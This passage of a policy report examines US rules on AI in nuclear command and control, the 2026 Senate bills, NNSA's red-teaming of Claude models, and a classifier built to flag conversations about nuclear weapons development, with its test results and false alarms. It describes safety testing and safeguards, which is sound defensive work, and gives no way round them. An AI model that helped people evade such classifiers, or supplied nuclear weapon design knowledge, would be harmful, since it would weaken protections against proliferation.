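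Outside readers have mostly found the memorandum reassuring. Nguyen and Horowitz assess it for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, sees "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy and welcomes the emphasis on a human chain of command. Klare (2026) goes further in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* and treats the testing requirements as a turn towards caution. Horowitz and Klare may well be right about military AI policy as a whole, which is what they were judging, but a president can keep the general principle and still cancel a specific prohibition.

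The omission was probably a by-product of the effort to get rid of Biden's memorandum, not a change in nuclear policy. The administration had repeated the broad pledge with Britain and France at the UN in October 2025, and a defence official had repeated a shorter version in February 2026. Officials who wanted to get rid of the memorandum had other reasons, including its procedures and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over limits on military use. They may have thought the posture review covered nuclear weapons well enough, or moved the clause into a secret document.

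NSM-25 was the only presidential order that told agencies to keep a person involved in *informing* a nuclear decision, and it is no longer in force. Several other protections did not depend on it. The president alone can order nuclear use, the rules on two-person control and nuclear certification remain, and Congress's statement of policy from December 2024 is still law. The joint pledge with Britain and France also remains and covers informing, but it is a promise to other governments, so a programme manager who ignored it would not be disobeying an order.

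### What was due by September

Trump also ordered three documents within 90 days, so by 3 September 2026. Any of them could restore the nuclear rule.

The classified annex is the most obvious candidate. Its stated purpose is "to address sensitive national security issues", which could mean nuclear command, intelligence sources, offensive hacking or all of these. It might repeat the old clause word for word, permit a particular use of AI in missile warning, or leave nuclear weapons out. It is unclear whether the White House met the deadline, and an annex could be in force without any announcement. A secret rule can bind officers cleared to read it, but it can do little to persuade a foreign government, and members of Congress can't cite it in public.

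The second document is a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon first published the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and that senior officials review some new autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that the phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition. Horowitz wrote in June that the content of the revision was unknown. It is still unclear whether the Pentagon finished the revision on time and what it would do about nuclear systems.

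Even a strict revision of the directive would be poorly suited to the nuclear rule, because the directive covers weapons, not warning software. The directive would also be less stable than before, since Trump wants it reviewed every year. The first version lasted about ten years before the Pentagon rewrote it.

The third document has had the least attention and may suit nuclear command best. Trump told the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, which include NC3 networks. A nuclear clause would fit in that policy. However, he also asked for the policy to be as consistent as possible with the budget office's guidance for civilian agencies, which was not written with missile warning in mind.

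Public statements since June have not settled the matter. In June Bloomberg revealed that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to the report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but was talking about targeting in general, not about nuclear forces.

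Liang reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth instructed his department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Memorandum 11 also bars any company from being able to switch off or degrade a system the military depends on. A supplier's terms of service therefore no longer reliably limit how the military uses its models, and whether it may let software launch a nuclear weapon depends more on whether any law forbids it.

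### What Congress has enacted

The closest thing to such a law is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces in full. The first half is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal effect. In it, Congress says AI could help strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and model how weapons work without testing them. It also asks for "particular care" that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

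The second half declares that it is US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress names three ways in which that could happen:

- Through "the functionality of weapons systems". An example would be software that weakened a lock meant to stop an unauthorised detonation.
- Through "the validation of communications from command authorities". A model that guessed whether a garbled launch message was genuine would undermine the crews' check of its codes.
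- Through "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". If software turned a president's order into a launch with no further human step, it would violate this principle.

The section uses the words "should not", which are weaker than AGORA's summary that it requires AI not to compromise nuclear safeguards. Congress wrote no prohibition, named no responsible official and asked for no report. A Pentagon lawyer could cite the section when objecting to a design, and a senator could cite it in a hearing, but approving the design would not in itself break the law.

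The policy statement in section 1638 is also narrower in scope than the posture review. It refers to "execution", which is what happens after the president decides, and doesn't cover the information that reaches the president beforehand. The opinion that precedes it describes early warning as a promising use of AI. A classifier that sent a missile alert straight to the president would probably be consistent with section 1638, although it would breach the 2022 pledge.

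A year later, Congress set up a Pentagon steering committee on AI, rather than making a rule, in section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act. According to FAS's *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the president signed the act on 18 December 2025. The committee's mandate is broad enough to include nuclear command. Its compulsory duties are light, according to LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law. The members have to meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, so they might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The act gives them no dedicated staff or budget. LawAI warns that such a committee can become a formality unless its senior members put real effort in.

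The committee's report is due about two weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's. A committee chair who wanted an answer on nuclear command could ask both groups for one in January, when the new Congress begins. Otherwise each group could reasonably assume that the other, or STRATCOM, was responsible for the subject.

### What the bills of 2026 would prohibit

Several senators tried to write an actual prohibition in 2026, and their bills ban noticeably different things.

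The narrowest bill is S. 4113. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, an unofficial summary, describes a ban on using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. The secretary of defence could waive a different part of the bill, on lethal force by autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that circumstances were extraordinary and that the system made no more errors than trained people would in the same conditions. The nuclear ban has no waiver, which is sensible because there is no record of nuclear launches from which to calculate an error rate.

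Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the broadest bill on 2 June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the department to use AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or "the execution of launching or detonating" one. It too has no waiver for the nuclear ban. A separate clause protects the use of AI to defend military networks and weapons from hackers, so a program that searched a nuclear command network for intruders would remain legal.

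The bill's drafting is contradictory, however. It bans these nuclear uses outright, but another section lists them among the "high-consequence" applications that the department could deploy once an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had approved them in writing. The ban would probably prevail, but a military lawyer could argue that written approval is enough. The sponsor could fix the contradiction by deleting one line.

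The approval procedure would be more useful for missile warning, which the ban doesn't cover. Before approving an application, the official would have to check that the department had tested it realistically, documented how it fails, written procedures for overriding it and arranged to monitor it after deployment. The secretary would have to identify an accountable person for each application, who would need enough information to understand the basis for its main outputs, as far as technically feasible. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. The bill's definition of a high-consequence application refers to "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", which would include a warning classifier. But the list of applications that the secretary is required to put through the procedure is shorter and omits nuclear command, so it is uncertain whether the classifier would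 need approval.

The version with the best chance of becoming law is in the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that the chairman, Roger Wicker, formally reported it five days later. According to Liang, the committee took most of its AI language from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted that language. The draft bans AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include Gillibrand's ban on using AI for targeting. The idea goes back to 2023, when Senator Ed Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, proposed a similar ban.

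The table compares these texts with the rule that Trump rescinded. It considers designs in which no person checks the software's work.

| Text | Warning goes straight to the president | Software selects nuclear targets | Software decides to launch | Software carries out the president's order without a crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework of October 2024 (rescinded) | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
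| Section 1638 (law) | Not covered | Not covered | Against stated policy, by implication | Against stated policy |
| S. 4113 | Not covered | Not covered | Barred only if the software also launches | Barred |
| S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | May need approval | Barred | Barred only if the software also launches | Barred |
| Senate committee's clause | Not covered | Not covered | Barred | Probably not covered |

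A law that bars AI only from executing a nuclear launch, or only from deciding on one, could leave a gap. Suppose a program concluded that an attack was under way and displayed an order to fire, and a crew obeyed it. A ban on execution by AI might not apply, because the crew executed the launch, though the president's sole authority to order one would still apply. If instead the president decided to launch, and software sent the message and fired the missiles from unattended silos, a ban on AI decisions would not clearly prevent it. A good statute would cover both cases, which drafters could do by adding a few words.

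All the narrow versions of the rule leave out most of what happens before a president decides. Software could judge whether an attack was real, estimate its size, choose which options to show and rank one of them first, all without launching or detonating a weapon. The omission matters because the military has some reason to give these jobs to AI, whereas no American official has publicly proposed letting a model fire the missiles.

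The House's defence bill is less detailed than the Senate's and gives the Pentagon more discretion, Liang reports, mainly telling it to update its directive on autonomous systems. But one provision in the House committee's draft covers what the Senate's nuclear ban leaves out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a requirement for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The listed examples include choosing targets and recommending strikes. Guidelines are weaker than a ban, and it isn't clear that the drafters had nuclear weapons in mind. The provision came from the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cyber and innovation, whereas its strategic forces subcommittee drafts the nuclear provisions.

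The Senate has a similar division. The nuclear ban is in the provisions on autonomy and AI. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) does not list it among the bill's notable nuclear provisions, which deal with missiles, warheads and construction projects.

### Where the bills stood in December

The House and Senate were still negotiating a final text on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the House passed its bill in July but the Senate never voted on its committee's version. Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the conflict with Iran. Staff have been reconciling the two bills since September, and the firm did not expect votes before December.

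AI is a small part of that dispute. Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expected the defence bill and the Pentagon's spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In early December the parties still hadn't agreed on spending totals, and government funding was due to run out on the 11th (Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*). Holland & Knight thought the defence bill would probably pass eventually, but the House committee's senior Democrat was unsure whether Trump would sign it.

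The nuclear clause could therefore disappear for reasons unrelated to its merits. It comes from a committee draft that the full Senate never passed, and negotiators in a hurry tend to drop provisions that only one side wants. If they drop it, or if the whole bill fails, the clause and the separate Senate bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January. Reed and Coons could then try again under a Democratic majority. The committee's 18 to 9 vote in June is a poor guide to support for the clause, because it was a vote on the whole defence bill. Gillibrand voted against the bill, as did Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, who had written AI proposals of their own.

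### The argument over a statutory ban

The best argument for a ban is that it would last. Trump ended NSM-25 with one line in his own memorandum, and he did not have to consult Congress or explain the decision. Section 1638, which Congress passed two months after NSM-25, is still in force. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues for putting much of Memorandum 11 into law because that would turn "a posture into a clear, credible commitment". He was mainly concerned with surveillance and autonomous weapons, but his reasoning applies at least as well to a pledge that other countries can't verify.

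A ban would also give people inside the Pentagon firmer grounds for refusal. Under the "any lawful use" policy, a contracting officer has no obvious ground to refuse a lawful but reckless project. A military officer has a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order, but not one that only contradicts a posture review. Congress could strengthen the ban by forbidding the department to spend money on a prohibited system, as Markey's 2023 proposal would have done, because auditors can trace spending even when the details of a programme are secret.

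Critics can fairly object that a statute's terms stay fixed while the technology changes, and some of the drafts show why. Gillibrand's bill uses the definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Some modern warhead fuzes estimate their own trajectory and adjust the height at which they detonate. Nobody intended to ban them, but lawyers would have to work out whether such a fuze counts as AI used in "detonating" a weapon. An amendment proposed to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June has a worse problem. It covers AI or weapon systems that would enable the "semiautonomous" delivery of a nuclear weapon, and a missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a person arguably does that already.

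Drafters can avoid most of this trouble by regulating what people must do before a launch instead of regulating the machine. A statute could prohibit any launch unless the president has decided on it and authorised people have acted to carry it out. It would not need to define AI, and it would apply equally to a neural network and a timer. The posture review's sentence takes this approach. Congress passes a defence act nearly every year, so it has regular chances to correct a mistake, although it may not use them unless someone complains.

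The objection about presidential authority is harder to answer. As commanders in chief, presidents of both parties have resisted laws that tell them how to run military operations. A statutory ban on launch decisions by software could protect the president's authority by keeping the decision in human hands, but it would also rule out an automatic system that a president might want as a last resort, even after careful thought. Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued for an AI-based system that could respond automatically, because faster missiles might leave no time for a president to decide.

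Congress has its own constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces, and it already uses this power on nuclear weapons. Existing law prohibits cutting the number of deployed land-based missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level, and the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would reinforce that prohibition. If Congress can require those missiles to stay on alert, it has a good claim to require human control over launching them. Its constitutional claim is weaker for a broader law that told the president which analysis to read during an attack, because such a law would interfere more directly with command.

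The other, practical reply is that submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so the country doesn't need an automatic response to make retaliation credible. An automatic system would add little benefit, and it could start a nuclear war by mistake. A future government that lost confidence in its submarines might judge the matter differently, and it could ask Congress to repeal the ban. Having to ask in public would be a drawback, but it seems a reasonable one for a decision of this size.

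A narrow ban could also be read as permitting what it leaves out, because lawyers often infer that legislators who prohibit one thing mean to permit similar things. If the Senate committee's clause became law, a contractor could argue that software may choose nuclear targets, despite what the 2022 pledge implies, because Gillibrand had proposed a ban on AI targeting and Congress left it out. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that the ban does not authorise any other use.

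Passing a law would not ensure that anyone obeyed it, either. Horowitz notes growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by Congress's rules. Most of the relevant programmes are secret, and few people outside the government would have standing to sue. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that autonomous and AI systems work as expected, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could be valuable if it included the nuclear command system.

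On balance, the narrow ban is worth passing. It would barely constrain the military, since the Pentagon says it has no plans to do what the ban forbids, and it would remain in force under a new president. But it deals with the least likely use of AI in nuclear command. A flat ban on AI in software that informs the president would be a mistake, because better warning could prevent a false alarm from starting a war. Gillibrand's approval procedure is more promising if Congress explicitly extends it to missile warning. A named under secretary would then have to state in writing that the testing was good enough, and would need a defensible answer to how many false alarms a nuclear power can accept.

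## Testing commercial AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge

The Pentagon can write rules for the software it buys, but it has much less control over chatbots that private companies sell to the public. Such a chatbot might help a government or a terrorist group design a nuclear weapon. Testing for this risk is difficult because the people who could recognise a dangerous answer work for the government and are not allowed to discuss it, while most staff at the company that owns the model may not know what a correct answer looks like.

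A company can test a model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry by writing questions and paying chemists to mark the answers. Testing its knowledge of nuclear weapons is harder because the information needed to mark the answers is secret. If the model answers a question about bomb design, an engineer at the company can't tell whether the answer is right or repeats a mistake from an old magazine. A scientist at Los Alamos probably could, but couldn't explain to the engineer which part was worrying.

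### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of information called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the materials for them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Unless the government has declassified it, this information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call it "born secret". Most other government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. People need a security clearance and a job that requires Restricted Data to see it.

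In 1979, the government persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from unclassified material and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

A language model might do as Morland did and combine the public material it was trained on into something that officials consider Restricted Data, even though nobody at the company that developed it has ever seen classified information. It isn't clear whether a model's output would legally count as Restricted Data before anyone had read it.

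The law also limits how a company can test its own model. The company can't simply hire retired weapons designers to write a realistic exam, because they must still keep the secrets they learned, and the questions themselves can reveal those secrets. Officials with clearances avoid confirming or denying claims about weapon design, since a foreign government would learn which of its guesses was right. A detailed test result would be secret for the same reason, but the company needs some of that detail to fix the model.

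### Who does which part

| Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Cleared staff; judgement about what the government can share | General power over what companies release |
| Weapons laboratories | Scientists who can judge an answer | Access to customers' conversations |
| CAISI | Experience of testing many models; agreements with developers | A clear nuclear role |
| Developers | The model, its safeguards and records of its use | Permission to know the right answers |

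CAISI's agreements with developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Leaving nuclear weapons to NNSA is sensible, because CAISI would otherwise have to borrow NNSA's scientists for every test. But as a result, CAISI, the government's main AI testing office, might pass a model that nobody has examined for nuclear risk.

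NNSA has the secure computers for this testing as well as the scientists. In June 2026, it announced a cloud service for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). It presented the service as part of its digital modernisation, but a laboratory could in principle use a similar service to test a commercial model against classified information.

### What NNSA did with Claude

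Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first frontier developer to work with NNSA and the national laboratories to test its models for nuclear weapons knowledge. In April 2024, experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which means they tried to make it misbehave. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Exclusive* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a Top Secret environment. Neither side disclosed the findings.

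After about a year, NNSA and Anthropic started to build a tool that Anthropic could use outside the secure setting. According to Anthropic, NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

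NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these from NNSA's example prompts, making some harmful and some innocent. It ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

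In results the company published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the innocent ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. The test was small, with a little over 300 prompts according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the percentages imply that roughly 220 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were innocent.

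The classifier flagged none of the 80 innocent prompts, but by the same rule of thumb that applied to the missile-warning classifier, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, and one in every 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, the classifier would flag about 100 innocent conversations for each real attempt. People or software would then have to sort through them.

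The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of its real traffic. During a period of heavy news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. The company considers this evidence that the classifier works, but has published no error rates from real use.

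Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and dismisses the project as "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She is right that the published figures don't show that Claude has dangerous knowledge. They measure how well the classifier recognises suspicious conversations, and NNSA's findings about the model's knowledge are secret.

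But Khlaaf assumes that dangerous knowledge has to come from secret documents, and the government went to court in 1979 because it believed otherwise. Even if the model's answers are useless, a company would want to know that someone is asking for them. The classifier is also cheap compared with most measures against nuclear proliferation. Its value is limited, though, because the hardest part of building a bomb is obtaining the uranium or plutonium.

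Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. The word "approach" is vague, and each company could choose whether to adopt it. NNSA would also have to repeat some of the work for each developer, because a list of warning signs is easier to share than the time of the scientists who wrote it.

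### Where nuclear testing fits in the June 2026 order

Donald Trump signed the executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists the officials in charge of designing the tests: the secretary of the treasury, the secretary of war acting through the director of the NSA, and the secretary of homeland security acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, but the list does not include the Department of Energy.

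The order therefore assigns the testing of commercial models to cyber and financial officials. They had 60 days to produce the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary arrangement for early access. The NSA director decides which models are covered, according to Fortune (2026).

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). It has kept the document private. People briefed on it said that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). National security risks could include nuclear ones, but a model that did badly on the hacking benchmark would still have no obvious route to NNSA.

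The framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This matters for nuclear risk because developers lose control of these models after release. If Claude were found to give out dangerous nuclear information, Anthropic could monitor conversations, block some answers or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can do none of these things once people have copied it, so only a test before release can prevent harm. Officials may have left open models out because the best ones have tended to trail the best closed ones, but a less capable model could still provide dangerous information.

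In NSM-25, Joe Biden asked the Energy Department to run classified tests of AI models. That request seems to have lapsed when Trump rescinded the memorandum, three days after he signed the June order, unless the classified annex to Memorandum 11 restored it. NNSA can still test any model that a developer offers, but it has no public order from the president to do so, and developers have no duty to offer their models.

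### CAISI loses two directors

Accounts differ on how CAISI lost its new head in April 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, but selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing his paperwork. An official thanked Burns and said the department was going in a different direction. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary that Burns had been ousted four days into the job (Khanna, 2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House asked Burns to resign, and that some officials blamed its feud with Anthropic. That motive is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed officials.

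Fall had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, so he might have been well placed to bring NNSA into CAISI's work. He resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting director, MeriTalk reported.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations until the new order was in place. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials complained that Cairncross was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios about the halt that month (Budd 2026), and Khanna raised it again in August.

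The halt has outlasted its original reason. Officials finished the framework in early August, but CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent director, and its $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, while others thought being closer to the president could bring more money and attention.

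Secrecy does less damage to the testing of AI models for nuclear knowledge than to CAISI's other work, because NNSA would never have published its detailed findings. The loss of leaders is probably worse, because if CAISI's testers came across a worrying answer about nuclear materials during some other test, someone senior would have to call NNSA and persuade the company to take it seriously.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

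In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude. The dispute had nothing to do with testing AI models for nuclear knowledge, but it affected NNSA's project. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already running on classified military networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses.

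The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do, and said it had no interest in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do. He said the two uses had never been in the company's contracts, and that Anthropic was willing to keep working with the Pentagon on other uses.

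On 27 February, about an hour before a deadline Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had set, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk". In law, the term normally refers to the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system, and Fortune (2026) found broad criticism of its use against an American company. When the Pentagon formally applied the label in March, it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability, according to Defense News' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*. Hegseth told Congress that the decision rested partly on a risk analysis and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon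 Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified network shortly afterwards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already accepted both principles in law and policy. If his description is accurate, the two companies' stated principles were similar, and the main difference was probably whether a company could enforce its own limits.

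Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the company had no hidden access to models in national security systems and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply Claude only days before he declared the company a risk.

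On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work. The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company said it was considering a further appeal.

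### The hypothetical missile attack

Some accounts of the dispute emphasise a conversation about nuclear war. The fullest is a Washington Post story, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed defence official said that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked Amodei in January whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

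The claim that the subject came up is reasonably well sourced. Semafor had already reported the meeting, and the company's denial, as the Post described it, concerned Amodei's answer. The account of his answer is poorly sourced, because it comes from one anonymous official on one side of a bitter argument. Later articles that repeat the story are not independent confirmation.

The question was also about defending against a nuclear attack, not about letting AI launch one. In the same story, the Pentagon renewed its promise to keep a human in the loop on decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Anthropic was not asking for anything weaker. The conversation doesn't show that the two sides disagreed about nuclear policy, though it may well have hardened attitudes.

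### What happened to NNSA's project

A week after Trump's announcement, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses" of Anthropic's technology (Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The outcome has not been made public. The Asia Society analysis later in the year still described the classified testing as ongoing, but identified no test after February.

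The review also covered the use of Claude at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Anthropic had announced that the laboratory had expanded its staff's access to Claude for research that included nuclear deterrence. The Energy Department was therefore both a customer of Anthropic and a tester of its product. Trump's instruction to stop using the technology did not distinguish between using Claude for research and testing it, although a government that distrusts a company has more reason to test its models.

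No public evidence shows that any official body weighed NNSA's interest against the Pentagon's before the announcement. The NSC could have done so, since the secretaries of war and energy both have votes there. Trump announced the ban on social media, and the Energy Department started its review afterwards. The White House helped repair relations with Anthropic in the spring, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but accounts of that effort don't mention NNSA's project. The September ruling doesn't require the Energy Department to stop working with the company, so the department's officials can presumably decide whether to continue.

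The ruling might also discourage developers from building safeguards. NNSA had helped Anthropic to identify conversations in which its model should not assist. The appeals court treated the company's ability to build restrictions into Claude as part of the reason to fear it. The two positions are compatible because the public version of a model can have limits that the military's version lacks. But a cautious company lawyer might now advise against accepting safeguards, even ones the government suggested, unless each contract stated exactly where they applied.

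### Who could stop a release

If NNSA's scientists tested an unreleased model and found that it could reliably correct mistakes in a weapon design, they would tell the company as much as the law allowed. The company would probably hold the model back, because few executives would want to be responsible for the consequences. No official has the specific job of stopping a company that decides to release such a model anyway.

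Several officials could try to block the release of a model that revealed nuclear weapons information. CAISI could make a recommendation, and the director of NSA could label the model as covered, though that label would lead only to voluntary steps. The Energy Department could ask the attorney general to seek a court order under the Atomic Energy Act, as the government did against the magazine *The Progressive*. The case would be strongest if the model produced actual Restricted Data, but a judge might not accept that releasing a model amounts to communicating everything it could be made to write. The government might also have to describe the secret to prove its case.

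The Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new Fable 5 model. The company disabled the model after the directive, which cited security. Sy and Hudgins called the step unprecedented. People involved described it to Axios as a blunt instrument, used in haste while officials and the company were on bad terms. A White House official said the administration had never wanted it to happen. The government can stop a release when it's worried enough, but it decides how to do so during the emergency.

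The administration is keeping testing voluntary partly to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", a phrase from the June order quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation. Developers fear that security officials will delay their products, but not all of them oppose government testing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role, and Altman has said that the company submitted its Astra model for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

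Voluntary testing also saves the time of NNSA's weapons scientists, who are limited in number and mostly have other work. If the law required them to examine every new chatbot, they would spend much of their time on models that can barely do undergraduate physics. A willing company is more likely to explain how its model works and to act on a hint when NNSA can't give the full reason. Anthropic's classifier depended on this cooperation.

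The arrangement between NNSA and Anthropic worked because it was small and had a definite task. Scientists with clearances looked for dangers, then wrote a version of their conclusions that people without clearances could use. Nobody had to create a new agency or declassify a weapon design. But the arrangement depended on Anthropic wanting the tests and on its good relations with the government, which ended in a single afternoon.

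A narrow testing requirement would deal with this better than general licensing of AI. Congress could require developers to offer their most capable models, including open ones, to NNSA before release, and let NNSA decline to test those that clearly pose no risk. Congress would also have to name the official who decides what happens after a bad test result. The secretary of energy is already responsible for protecting the secrets and has a vote on the NSC, but knows much less than the commerce secretary about the consequences of delaying a product that millions of people are waiting to use.

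## Talks with China and the other nuclear powers about AI

The United States has opened formal talks on AI with China twice. Officials from the NSC and the State Department led the first talks, a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The Treasury leads the second, which grew out of tariff negotiations in 2026. Neither has been mainly about nuclear weapons, but the two governments could use talks like these to explain what their promises of human control mean, or to agree how to warn each other if software malfunctions during a crisis.

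### One meeting in Geneva

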